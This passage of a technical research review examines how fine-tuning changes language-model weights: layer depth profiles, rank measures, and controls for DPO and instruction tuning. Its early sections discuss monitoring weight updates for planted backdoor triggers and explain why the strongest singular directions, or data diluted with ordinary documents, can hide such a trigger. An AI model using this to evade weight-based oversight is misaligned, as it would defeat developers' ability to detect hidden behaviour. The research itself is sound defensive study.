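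Mixing in ordinary data weakened the traces considerably, even with only 4,000 ordinary documents added to 40,000 about the false facts. With 40,000 ordinary documents, the investigators' average grade no longer rose above 2. Llama-3.2-1B also learned the false facts less well when the data was mixed, which may explain part of its weaker trace. The other two models mostly retained the false facts, so a model can learn what it was meant to learn without leaving an easily readable average shift.

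Similarly, Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training, and weaker but partly readable traces of training for a broader domain. When they compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with its original base model, so that the difference included all the chat training, the investigator still found the narrow topic. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for real post-training.

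The same objection applies to part of the evidence for monitoring weights. For their fully fine-tuned models, Zhong and Raghunathan used 1,252 examples, half of which contained the trigger. A developer's training data might contain a few examples with the trigger among millions without it. Nobody has tested whether mixing in that much ordinary data would push the trigger out of the 20 strongest directions, as it pushes false facts out of the average activation shift.

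### What the strongest directions can miss

A direction's effect depends on both its singular value σᵢ and the size of real inputs' components along vᵢ, so a weak direction can have a larger effect than a strong one. A direction with σᵢ = 10 adds 1 if the input's component along vᵢ is 0.1, while a direction with σᵢ = 1 adds 5 if that component is 5. A behaviour that appears only on rare inputs could therefore depend on a weak direction.

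Even when a model has only one planted trigger, the strongest direction may not be the one that reveals it. In their most detailed example, Zhong and Raghunathan found that the 12th strongest direction of layer 4's attention output cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without. They would have missed it if they had kept only the top 10. There is no general reason to expect the top 20 to be enough, and in a 4,096-dimensional stream they leave out more than 99 percent of the possible directions.

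A behaviour can also be spread over so many directions that none of them reveals it. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and 100 singular values of 1, and the behaviour depends equally on the 100 weak directions. The top 20 directions hold about 60 percent of the update's energy but include only 19 of the 100 that produce the behaviour. Yang and colleagues found a similar spread in how DPO reduces toxicity. Labelling the weak directions one by one could also be unreliable, because singular vectors with nearly equal singular values are unstable.

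Strong directions may instead reflect general drift, meaning side effects of training. In layer 22, Chopra found that about half or more of the features closest to the main components were "collateral", such as trivia about people and places. The share was 7 of 10 for mathematics and 5 of 10 for refusal training. He concludes that the dominant direction of change is mostly unrelated to the task. In layer 7, however, collateral features were clearly the largest group only for mathematics.

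Two problems weaken this conclusion. The sorting instructions made "collateral" the default label for any feature unrelated to an assistant's abilities, so a random sample might contain just as many collateral features. The matched features must also overlap heavily. Chopra reports ten features whose cosines with a single component are above 0.5 in absolute value, so their squares add up to more than 2.5. If the features were at right angles to one another, that sum could be at most 1. The component may therefore match something the features share, such as a single very large coordinate, rather than any of the topics in their labels.

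A direct test of what the strongest directions contain would rebuild each matrix with only the top k components of its update,

$$W_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

and then with only the remaining ones. If a hidden behaviour survives in the second version, monitoring the top k directions isn't enough to detect everything that produces it. If the second version loses the behaviour but keeps the model's new general abilities, the strongest directions are a good place to look.

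## Whether weight change is concentrated in late layers

Many people think fine-tuning mostly changes the layers nearest the output, but some of the evidence comes from activations, which can change a lot in a layer even if its weights don't. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, traces this view to studies of BERT, such as one from 2020 in which Merchant and colleagues tracked activations during fine-tuning and found that they changed more in later layers. Several common practices depend on this view, including freezing the lower layers, placing LoRA modules only near the output and giving later layers higher learning rates.

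### Three measures of change

The absolute weight change of a layer is the norm of its update, ‖ΔW‖. The relative change divides this by the norm of the layer's original weights, ‖W‖. The two can vary differently with depth. If an early layer has weights of norm 50 and an update of norm 0.05, and a late layer has weights of norm 100 and an update of norm 0.10, the absolute change is twice as large in the late layer, but the relative change is 0.1 percent in both.

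Activation change compares the residual stream of the base model with that of the fine-tuned model on the same text. Write hₗ for the stream entering layer l, fₗ for what the base model's layer adds to it, and a prime for the fine-tuned versions. If Dₗ = h′ₗ − hₗ is the shift on entering the layer, the shift on leaving it is

$$D_{l+1} = D_l + \big[f_l(h'_l) - f_l(h_l)\big] + \big[f'_l(h'_l) - f_l(h'_l)\big].$$

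Dₗ comes from the layers below. The first bracket is the old layer's response to the shifted input, and only the second bracket comes from the layer's own weight update.

Suppose the first bracket is zero and every layer's update adds a shift of length 1. After 32 layers, the total shift has length 32 if all the shifts point the same way, and about 5.7 if they are at right angles. In both cases the activations change most after the last layer, although every layer contributed equally. The residual stream also usually gets longer with depth, so the shift divided by that length rises more slowly and may stay flat.

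A layer's activations can change even when its own weights are frozen, because its input can change. Billa trained BERT-base to predict masked words while keeping the lower six of its 12 layers frozen. Activations in those six layers still changed, by 0.058 near the input and 0.090 at 40 percent of the depth, on a scale from 0 to about 1.41. This was two-thirds of the change in the same layers when Billa trained the whole model at one learning rate. The shift presumably came from the embeddings, which feed the first layer and seem to have remained trainable.

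### How weight change varies with depth

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a J-shaped profile of weight change across the layers of fine-tuned OLMo2 models. In OLMo2-13B, the norm of a layer's update was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. If the rise was roughly linear, the last fifth of the layers holds about 39 percent of the total squared change. That is about twice its share of the layers, but most of the change is still in the earlier layers.

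The profile covers only the query, key, value and attention output matrices, so it leaves out the MLP, which has most of a layer's weights. It also measures absolute change, so if the late layers' attention weights have about twice the norm of the early layers', the relative change is about the same in both. Without the base norms, we can't tell whether fine-tuning changed the late layers proportionally more.

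In a much larger study, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters, using ten datasets that covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. On average, the absolute weight change again grew towards the upper layers. The rise is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to OLMo2, but this result doesn't settle whether the relative change also grows.

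Reinforcement learning can spread weight change more evenly across layers. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve programming problems, starting each run from the same supervised fine-tuned model. Some runs rewarded any program that passed tests with small inputs, while others also required it to pass tests with large inputs, which slow programs fail. The weight differences had high rank, and their squared size was nearly the same in most layers.

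### Whether larger gradients explain the rise

Zhao and colleagues suggest that late layers change more because the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it travels back through the network. With plain gradient descent, a weaker signal would produce smaller updates, since each update is proportional to the gradient. Adam largely removes this effect by rescaling the updates. If every gradient in a layer became 100 times smaller, the steps would stay almost the same, unless the gradients were so tiny that the small constant Adam adds to its divisor mattered.

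The consistency of the gradients matters much more than their size, because steps in the same direction add up while random steps mostly cancel. Late layers might move further because their gradients agree more from one batch to the next, even if those gradients are no larger. If consistency is similar at every depth, Adam should change the weights by nearly the same absolute amount in every layer, as Zheng and colleagues found with a variant of Adam.

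Layers whose weights change by the same absolute amount can still differ in relative change. A step of 0.00002 is 0.1 percent of a weight of 0.02 but 0.2 percent of a weight of 0.01, so layers with smaller weights change proportionally more.

Layer-wise learning-rate decay is another possible cause, because it gives later layers higher learning rates. Billa's standard setting multiplies the rate by 0.95 for each layer below the top, so the lowest layer has about 57 percent of the top layer's rate in a 12-layer model and 31 percent in a 24-layer one. With this setting alone, we couldn't tell whether larger changes in late layers came from the model or from the learning-rate schedule. Billa also repeated the experiments with one learning rate for all layers.

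### How activation change varies with depth

Billa fine-tuned 15 models with between 110 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but he included a state-space model (Mamba) and a recurrent network (RWKV), which process text differently. In the main experiments he recorded activations for 290 fixed inputs at seven depths, before and after training. To compare them, he centred each set of activations, scaled it to length one, and rotated one set to match the other as closely as possible. If X and Y are the two scaled sets and R is the best rotation, the Procrustes distance is

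$$\|X - YR\|_F,$$

which runs from 0 to √2, or about 1.41. The scaling prevents the growing length of the stream from inflating the distance in late layers. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances, so a positive slope means that change tends to increase towards the output.

The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs. The exception was a run on CodeGen, a code model, with a slope of about −0.03. But 38 of the positive runs are weak evidence because they froze the lower half of the layers, which almost guarantees a positive slope. Without them, the slope was positive in 151 of 152 runs.

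Removing the learning-rate decay hardly changes the result. The table gives the slopes for each model's pretraining objective, which is masked-word prediction for BERT and next-token prediction for the others. The middle column is calculated from the distances Billa reports at each depth. The last column comes from an experiment that equalises the relative size of every layer's update.

| Model | Learning rate decays by layer | Same learning rate everywhere | Relative update size equalised |
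|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.257 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.523 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.267 | 0.160 |

A positive slope doesn't always mean that the last layer changes most. Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, which teaches a model to give similar representations to two versions of the same sentence. The distance was 0.13 near the input, about 1.17 through the middle and 0.57 at the output. The line fitted to these distances has a slope of 0.418, even though the output changed about half as much as the middle. Billa describes all 189 profiles as monotonic or nearly so, but this one isn't.

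How concentrated the change appears also depends on the measure. Billa reports that the final layer accounts for essentially all the change in OPT-125m, as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in the two models. Measured by Procrustes distance, the final layer accounts for only 56 percent of the summed change for next-token prediction. A few very large coordinates may dominate CKA in the middle layers and hide changes in the other coordinates. If Billa took the final reading after the model's last normalisation step, which rescales those large coordinates, part of the jump at the output could be an artefact.

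Zhao and colleagues also found a late rise when they compared released base models with their supervised fine-tuned versions. In OLMo2-32B, the CKA similarity stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The drop is clear, but 0.94 is still high. The distance between the two models' average activations changed much more sharply, rising from below 1 in most layers to over 12 in the last five layers. However, that distance isn't scaled by activation size, and they also found that activations become far larger in the last fifth of the layers in both base and fine-tuned models, so the same proportional change would look much bigger there.

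The evidence linking activation change to weight change is a correlation of −0.79 across the layers of OLMo2-13B, where layers with larger updates had activations less similar to the base model's. But almost any two quantities that rise or fall steadily with depth will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. Similarity would fall with depth even if the updates were all the same size, because shifts from earlier layers accumulate.

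Zhao and colleagues also decoded each layer's activations directly into next-token predictions. In OLMo2-32B, accuracy stayed below 5 percent for the first 50 layers, then rose above 60 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, within the last 14. They connect this rise to the fine-tuned task emerging in those layers. But a base model's predictions also have to become decodable near the output, so the rise is weak evidence of where fine-tuning acted.

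### The equal-step control

To see whether larger updates cause the late rise in activation change, Billa equalised the relative size of each layer's update. After every optimiser step, he rescaled the layer's change so that

$$\frac{\|\Delta W_l\|}{\|W_l\|} = 0.001$$

for every layer l, and left its direction alone. He applied this "equal-step" control to five transformers with two designs. In sequential blocks, the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it. In parallel blocks, attention and the MLP read the same stream and the model adds both outputs. Each model had two objectives based on predicting words and two contrastive ones, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, which compare representations of related texts.

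| Block design | Models | Positive slopes, word prediction | Positive slopes, contrastive objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | BERT-base, OPT-125m, GPT-2 medium | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Parallel | Pythia-160m, CodeGen-350M | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The slope persisted in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks and 2 of 8 with parallel blocks. The parallel count excludes a slope of +0.018 in Pythia, which Billa counts as positive in another tally. Billa concludes that the late rise has more than one cause. He attributes it to the structure of the model's representations in cases where it persists, and to larger updates in late layers in cases where it disappears.

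Results from larger models weaken the conclusion about block design. With next-token prediction, the equal-step slope in the sequential-block OPT models fell from 0.296 at 125 million parameters to 0.099 at 1.3 billion. In the parallel-block Pythia models, it rose from zero at 160 million parameters to 0.265 at 1.4 billion. Billa says the difference narrowed, but the order also reversed, with the larger Pythia model having a higher slope than the larger OPT model. The five original models also differ in training data, tokeniser and size, so something other than block design may explain their different results.

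The control is also imperfect, because it equalises the size of each step but not the total change. Suppose two layers each take 15,625 steps of 0.1 percent of their norm, the number of steps Billa used in the larger models. If one layer's steps point in random directions, it ends up about 12.5 percent of its norm from where it started. A layer whose steps partly align ends up much further away. A slope that remains under this control could therefore come from larger total updates in late layers.

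Accumulation is another reason to expect a positive slope. Even if the total relative change were equal in every layer, shifts from earlier layers would carry into later ones. The slopes that remain could therefore arise without late layers having any special role in learning the new task.

In the cases where the slope disappears, equal steps often changed activations far more than standard training did, although Billa says he chose the step size to produce about as much change. In OPT-125m with SimCSE, standard training produced a distance of 0.009 near the input and 0.485 at the output. With equal steps, the distances were 1.19 and 0.786. The early value is close to the maximum of 1.41, so the training had disrupted the early representations almost completely. Billa explains that this objective gives the early layers almost no gradient, and that rescaling turns that small gradient into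 large, noisy updates. This is plausible, but it means that the negative slope was measured in a model whose early layers had been damaged by the control, so we learn little from it about why late layers change more in an ordinary run.

Pythia-160m with next-token prediction is another example. Its slope is zero even though the distance rises from 0.37 near the input to 0.96 at 40 percent of the depth, then falls to 0.48 at the output. Repeating the control with several smaller step sizes would show whether these profiles persist when the total change matches that of normal fine-tuning.

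Billa did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and every run used Wikipedia text. The experiments are evidence about fine-tuning in general, but the results could differ for chat models.

### Evidence that the middle layers matter more

Harada and colleagues suggest that the largest weight changes are not the ones that matter most to the new behaviour. At each depth, they calculated the correlation between the size of the weight change and the improvement in benchmark accuracy. The correlation peaked at about 60 percent of the depth, although the weight change was larger in later layers.

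This correlation is measured across fine-tuned models, so it depends on how much each layer's change varies from one model to another. If the last layer changed by 10 units in every model, that change would not correlate with accuracy, even if every model needed it. If a middle layer changed by 4 to 6 units, and changed more in models that improved more, its change would correlate strongly with accuracy. The result makes middle-layer change a useful indicator of successful training, but only an intervention can show that it causes the improvement.

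In one such intervention, Zhao and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in base models with the corresponding blocks from the fine-tuned models, and the other way round. In OLMo2-13B, replacing the first fifth of layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They report the same general pattern on other tests and models.

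These effects are too small to support strong conclusions. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the sampling error of an accuracy score is about 0.004 even on the full test. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error, but a difference of 0.001 is still only about 14 questions. Fine-tuning may also have changed MMLU accuracy very little, in which case there would be almost no change to locate with the swap.

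Zheng and colleagues' experiment is more informative because their two models behaved differently. The model trained with the loose reward wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while the one trained with the strict reward wrote more programs with wrong answers. Swapping only the middle half of the layers reproduced the full shift in behaviour. Squared weight differences were nearly uniform across most layers, so the middle half probably held only about half of the total. This is direct evidence that equal amounts of weight change at different depths can have very unequal effects. However, the experiment concerns the difference between two kinds of reinforcement learning on code, and doesn't locate everything that either model learned from reinforcement learning.

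### Training only the middle layers

If the useful weight changes are mostly in the middle layers, training only those layers should be enough. Zhao and colleagues divided OLMo2 models into five equal segments and applied LoRA to different combinations of them. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, for the best combination they report in each model. Depth is measured from the input.

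| Model | Layers trained (percent of depth) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with all layers trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 20 to 40 | 37.5 | 28 |
| OLMo2-13B | 20 to 80 | 30 | 27 |
| OLMo2-32B | 20 to 60 | 32 | 29 |

Training only the first or last fifth of the layers did worse. The first fifth gave 22 percent in the 13-billion-parameter model and 25 percent in the largest model. In OLMo2-1B, the last fifth gave 13.5 percent, compared with 19 percent for all layers.

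The gain in the 7-billion-parameter model is large, but the model's best segment is the second fifth from the input, which doesn't fit well with the paper's description of it as "upper-middle". The abstract also gives the largest gain as 10.2 percent, while the difference between 37.5 and 28 is 9.5 points. In the other two models the gain was only 3 points, and the best combination was different each time. Choosing the best of several combinations after seeing their scores biases the comparison with a single baseline in their favour. If ten combinations were equally good, the best would beat their average by about 1.5 standard deviations by chance.

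Training all the layers may also have done worse because it changed the model too much. At the same learning rate, LoRA in every layer can have a larger combined effect than LoRA in one segment. One could test this by tuning the learning rate separately for each combination and comparing the best results.

Zhao and colleagues divided OLMo2-13B more finely, into ten segments, which gives a clearer picture of the last layers, though the test they used is questionable. They measured accuracy on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about social groups. Accuracy rose from 45.0 percent with the first segment trained to 47.7 percent with the fifth, then fell to 38.2 percent with the last. If the task was to say whether a statement is toxic, guessing would be right about half the time, so the differences may reflect each model's bias toward one answer more than what it had learned.

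Billa's experiments give little support for restricting training to a few layers. He compared placing LoRA in the layers where activations had changed most, in randomly chosen layers, and in all layers at a lower rank, keeping the number of trainable parameters about the same.

| Model and objective | Layers with the most activation change | Random layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, masked words | 2.440 | 2.305 | 2.257 |
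| BERT-base, next sentence | 0.694 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| Mamba, next token | 1.178 | 1.180 | 1.148 |
| Mamba, Barlow Twins | 96.55 | 97.73 | 94.39 |

Training every layer was best in all four cases. In BERT, choosing the layers with the most activation change was worse than choosing at random, as one might expect if most of that change comes from earlier layers. In Mamba, it was slightly better. These runs measure how well the model fits its objective, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics problems, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they weaken the case that the middle layers are the best place to train in general.

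Billa also trained BERT and Mamba starting with the layers nearest the output, adding lower layers in each run. For masked-word prediction, BERT needed the top six of its 12 layers to come within 5 percent of the loss from full fine-tuning. For next-token prediction, Mamba needed only the top two of 24. With SimCSE, both models needed every layer. The number of layers that need training therefore depends heavily on the model and the task.

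### Whether late layers are where models forget

Zhao and colleagues interpret the large changes near the output as a sign that new information overwrites old features there, and that forgetting therefore happens mainly in the late layers. They argue that new knowledge in the middle layers joins the old without displacing it. As direct evidence, they measured OLMo2-13B's perplexity on two sets of instructions after training different parts of the model with LoRA. They treat a rise above the base model's perplexity as a sign of forgetting.

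| Layers trained | Perplexity on IFEval | Perplexity on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.53 | 13.58 |
| Third and fourth fifths | 14.54 | 13.60 |
| First fifth | 14.61 | 13.63 |
| Last fifth | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| All | 14.70 | 13.76 |

Training the last fifth raised perplexity more than training the middle, as their account predicts. But the largest rise in the table is about 1.3 percent, and training the first fifth also raised perplexity more than training the middle. Both test sets consist of instructions for assistants, so they are a poor sample of what the base model learned in pretraining. The comparison also doesn't account for how much each version learned or how far its weights moved, so a version that barely changed would seem to forget very little.

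Other evidence is mixed. Billa cites a 2021 study by Ramasesh and colleagues that found deeper layers disproportionately responsible for forgetting. But Jin and colleagues recovered most of a language model's lost performance on the changed card-game rules by restoring the original singular vectors in only the first quarter of its layers, so at least some of the damage in that model depended on early layers.

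A stronger test would take a fine-tuned model that has clearly lost an ability and restore the base weights in one segment of layers at a time. If the late layers are responsible, restoring them should bring back the ability, and undoing an equally large change in the middle layers should do much less. The model would also have to keep the skill it gained from fine-tuning, since restoring all the base weights would bring back the lost ability too.

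### What the rival explanations predict

The late rise could reflect forgetting, but it could also occur because late layers control the style of the output, such as its tone and format, and so have to change when a base model becomes an assistant. It could also be an artefact of optimisation that has little to do with what the model learns. These explanations predict different effects from restoring the late layers of a fine-tuned model, and they differ on which runs should show the most late change.

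| Explanation | Effect of restoring the base model's late layers | Where late change should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Output style | The base model's style returns, but answers stay mostly correct | Training data in an unfamiliar format |
| Forgetting | Lost abilities return | Runs that forget more after learning the new task equally well |
| Optimisation artefact | No more effect than restoring an equal amount of change elsewhere | Runs with particular optimisers or learning rates, even if behaviour is the same |

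The style explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that training only the last fifth of OLMo2-1B gave poor results in mathematics. Late layers might control an answer's style while earlier ones do the reasoning. But the experiment measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether training those layers changed the model's style. Harada and colleagues' correlations would also fit the style explanation, because changes in style needn't improve benchmark scores.

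Billa found that the slope depends on what the model learns more than we would expect if optimisation were the whole explanation. Before any fine-tuning, he measured how much each objective's last-layer gradient differed from that of the pretraining objective. In eight of nine models, objectives with larger differences tended to produce steeper slopes. However, each correlation uses only four or five objectives, and much of the pattern comes from comparing objectives that predict words with contrastive objectives, which compare whole sentences. The contrastive objectives act on a representation taken from the end of the network, so they may produce steep slopes for reasons unrelated to how much their gradients differ from the pretraining gradient.

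In the equal-step runs, changing only the relative size of each step removed the slope in Pythia-160m, so optimisation does affect the depth profile. This doesn't show that late change is irrelevant to behaviour, because Billa didn't test whether the models trained with equal steps had learned the same thing. Comparing runs with the same behaviour but different depth profiles would show whether behaviour depends on late change. If a model can reach the same style and accuracy with much less change near the output, the usual late rise comes more from the optimiser than from what the task requires.

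## Whether these patterns are specific to alignment training

A pattern in the updates of aligned models is evidence about alignment only if training for other purposes doesn't produce it. Continued pretraining on Wikipedia also produced Ruscio and Thompson's read-side pattern, so that pattern is not specific to alignment training. Altaf applies a similar test to the rank of the update, which researchers often use to summarise how many directions fine-tuning changes. The common measures of rank can give very different values for the same matrix, so whether a change looks small and targeted or diffuse can depend on the measure used.

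### Four measures of rank

A fully fine-tuned update almost always has full rank, because none of its singular values is exactly zero. Researchers therefore use measures of rank that take into account how large the singular values are. The table defines four of them and applies each to a 100 × 100 update with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example (maximum 100) |
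|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values at least 1 percent as large as σ₁ | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank (eRank) | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 88 |
| 90 percent energy rank | Fewest directions that together hold 90 percent of the energy | 81 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 2 |

This update is full-rank by the threshold count but has a stable rank of only 2. Both measures are correct, since all 100 directions are present and the strongest one holds half of the energy.

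The maximum is a poor standard of comparison, because even a random matrix falls short of it. For an m × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries, the stable rank is close to

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)^2},$$

which is only a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix. A measured rank is therefore hard to interpret without the value for noise of the same shape.

### Comparing an update with noise

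Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives each measure as a fraction of its maximum, averaged over matrices.

| Measure | SFT update | Noise | Gap below noise (%) | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2 | 0.976 |
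| eRank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12 | 0.846 |
| 90 percent energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24 | 0.590 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78 | 0.178 |

The update's stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its strongest direction holds 4.2 percent of the energy, compared with 0.6 percent for noise. Most of the update's energy is still in a long tail of weaker directions. The update and noise differ by only 2 percent in the threshold count, but that count depends on an arbitrary cutoff. The gap grows to 18 percent if one counts only singular values above 10 percent of the largest.

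These averages combine types of matrix that differ widely. The query and key updates have stable ranks about an eighth that of noise, while the value updates have about half. Ruscio and Thompson also found that query and key updates align with the layer's main input directions much more than value updates do. The two findings may have a common cause, because an update with much of its energy along a few input directions also has a low stable rank.

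### Why studies call updates both low-rank and high-rank

The idea that fine-tuning is low-dimensional owes much to Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained only d numbers, z, and used a fixed random projection P to spread them over all of a model's parameters:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(z).$$

With d = 207, RoBERTa-Large reached 90 percent of its fully fine-tuned performance at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. On a larger dataset of duplicate questions, it needed d = 774. This 90 percent threshold is lenient, since a model that scores 85 percent after full fine-tuning needs only 76.5 percent to meet it, and guessing on a yes-or-no task already scores about 50 percent.

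This intrinsic dimension is how many adjustable numbers training needs, not the rank of any weight matrix. If d were 1, a dense random projection would change each matrix by a single number times a fixed random matrix, and that random matrix would almost certainly have full rank. The experiment shows that training needs few adjustable numbers, but it doesn't measure how many directions an ordinary update has.

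In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and counted the directions needed to hold 90 percent of the update's energy. Even at the earliest checkpoint, this number was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it grew with further training. They also found that adding slight Gaussian noise to a base matrix gives a spectrum much like that of the fine-tuned matrix, and concluded that the fine-tuned spectrum is unremarkable. But most of that spectrum comes from the base matrix, so the comparison gives little information about the update.

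Biderman and colleagues warn that instruction tuning might produce lower-rank updates than their long training runs on code. In Altaf's small model, the instruction update still needed 54 percent of the possible directions, so it was high-rank by the same measure. However, a high-rank update doesn't mean that the task requires one. When Biderman and colleagues trained on programming instructions, LoRA at rank 256 scored 49.8 percent on a programming test, about the same as full fine-tuning at 49.7 percent. In continued pretraining on code, LoRA at the same rank scored 22.4 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for full fine-tuning.

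### Training on Wikipedia, code and scrambled text

Comparing updates with noise is a weak test, since even the pretrained weights have a stable rank well below that of noise. To find out whether instruction tuning produces distinctive updates, Altaf compared it with training on Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with their words in random order. The scrambled articles keep the same word frequencies but leave almost nothing else to learn. The runs used the same optimiser settings and number of tokens on two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. The table gives the stable rank of each update as a fraction of the maximum.

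| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

In Qwen, the first three values are nearly the same. In SmolLM2, they differ by more than the variation between random seeds, but the value for the instruction update falls between the other two. A concentrated update is therefore not a sign of instruction tuning, at least in models of this size.

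The controls don't match instruction tuning in every respect. Python files are long, so the code runs took only about 700 optimiser steps, compared with about 1,850 for instruction tuning. Additional code runs matched the instruction-tuning step count but used about 2.6 times as many tokens as the shorter code runs. Their stable ranks rose to 0.114 and 0.042, further from the instruction values. Instruction tuning also computed the loss only on the answers, while the other runs computed it on every token. Any of these differences might hide a small effect of the content, but they are unlikely to hide a large one in both models.

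Training on scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates, with 9 percent of the energy in a single direction in Qwen and 21 percent in SmolLM2. One possible reason is that a model with little else to learn keeps making the same adjustment towards frequent words. To test this in Qwen, Altaf used the unembedding to convert the strongest direction of each down-projection update into a change in logits, and correlated that change with how often each token occurred in the training data. Over the last third of the layers, the average correlation was 0.33 for scrambled text, 0.25 for instructions and 0.19 for code. A shift towards frequent tokens therefore seems common in fine-tuning and doesn't fully explain why scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates.

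Two updates can have the same stable rank but point in different directions. Altaf therefore also compared updates in pairs, using the subspace spanned by each update's 16 strongest output directions. The overlap score is the mean squared cosine that Ruscio and Thompson use, and random subspaces score 0.02 to 0.04.

| Updates compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, different seed and sample | 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.34 to 0.51 |
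| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Runs on the same kind of data produce more similar directions than runs on different data, so the data affects the directions. But the directions from instruction tuning differ from those for Wikipedia or code no more than the Wikipedia and code directions differ from each other. Even runs on different data overlap at least four times as much as random subspaces, so part of the direction comes from the base model or the training method.

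### Real and swapped preferences

Preference training needs a different control because its data comes in pairs. Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of responses, starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen model. For the control, Altaf used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of them, which left no consistent preference to learn. On about 190 held-out pairs, the DPO model favoured the better response 65 percent of the time and the control 51 percent.

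The DPO and control updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank (0.053 and 0.055). Their directions overlapped by 0.27, compared with 0.28 for two real DPO runs with different seeds. Learning the preferences therefore had almost no effect on stable rank or overlap.

The overlap score does not depend on the sign of an update. At the start of training, swapping the responses in a pair reverses the sign of that pair's gradient. A gradient G and its reverse −G have the same singular subspaces, so their overlap is 1 even though they push the model in opposite directions. Real and swapped DPO can therefore have high overlap but different effects on behaviour, and the two models did differ on the held-out pairs.

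The comparison between seeds also isn't fully matched, because the second DPO run used a different sample of pairs while the control used the same prompts and responses as the first run. This shared text may have raised the control's overlap with the first run enough to make up for the missing preferences. A second run of real DPO on the same pairs in a different order would be a better reference. Another option is to train with every label swapped and subtract that update from the real one, as Fierro and Roger do with opposite behaviours.

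The DPO result comes from one model with 500 million parameters, and 65 percent is a modest preference, though a second seed reached 74 percent. Preference training that changes behaviour much more might leave a clearer pattern in the weight updates. Altaf is the sole author and is withholding the code during review, so other researchers can't yet easily check these runs.

Among 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters, the updates had a stable rank 1.6 to 27 times lower than noise, and again the instruction-tuned models did not stand out. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a model specialised for code, had a more concentrated update than the instruction-tuned model of the same size, but at 1.5 billion parameters the instruction-tuned model's update was more concentrated. These pairs extend the noise comparison to larger models, but they differ too much in data and amount of training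 to serve as controls.

### Whether an unchanged effective rank makes post-training superficial

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it what style or format to answer in. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this in the weights of one Llama and two Qwen models. They computed the eRank of whole weight matrices, not of updates, before and after post-training, and found that it hardly changed. In layer 4 of Qwen3-14B, for example, the key matrix had an eRank of 935 both times. They inferred that post-training largely preserves the singular subspaces of the weights and is therefore superficial.

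The inference about subspaces doesn't follow, because eRank depends only on the singular values. Replacing all of a matrix's singular vectors with random ones would leave its eRank unchanged. It is also unsurprising that the singular values are stable after such a small update.

Altaf tested this by replacing the post-training update with a random one of the same size. In all seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, both the real and random updates changed the eRank of the weights by at most 0.5 percent. The random update changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real one, so post-training isn't equivalent to noise, but the difference can only be seen by comparing the two updates.

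The effects on behaviour were completely different. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for Qwen3-0.6B.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Change in eRank of the weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5 | |
| Base plus Gaussian update, first draw | 4.1 | 0.50 |
| Base plus Gaussian update, second draw | 4.8 | not reported |
| Base plus update with the real singular values and random directions | 5.8 | 0.48 |
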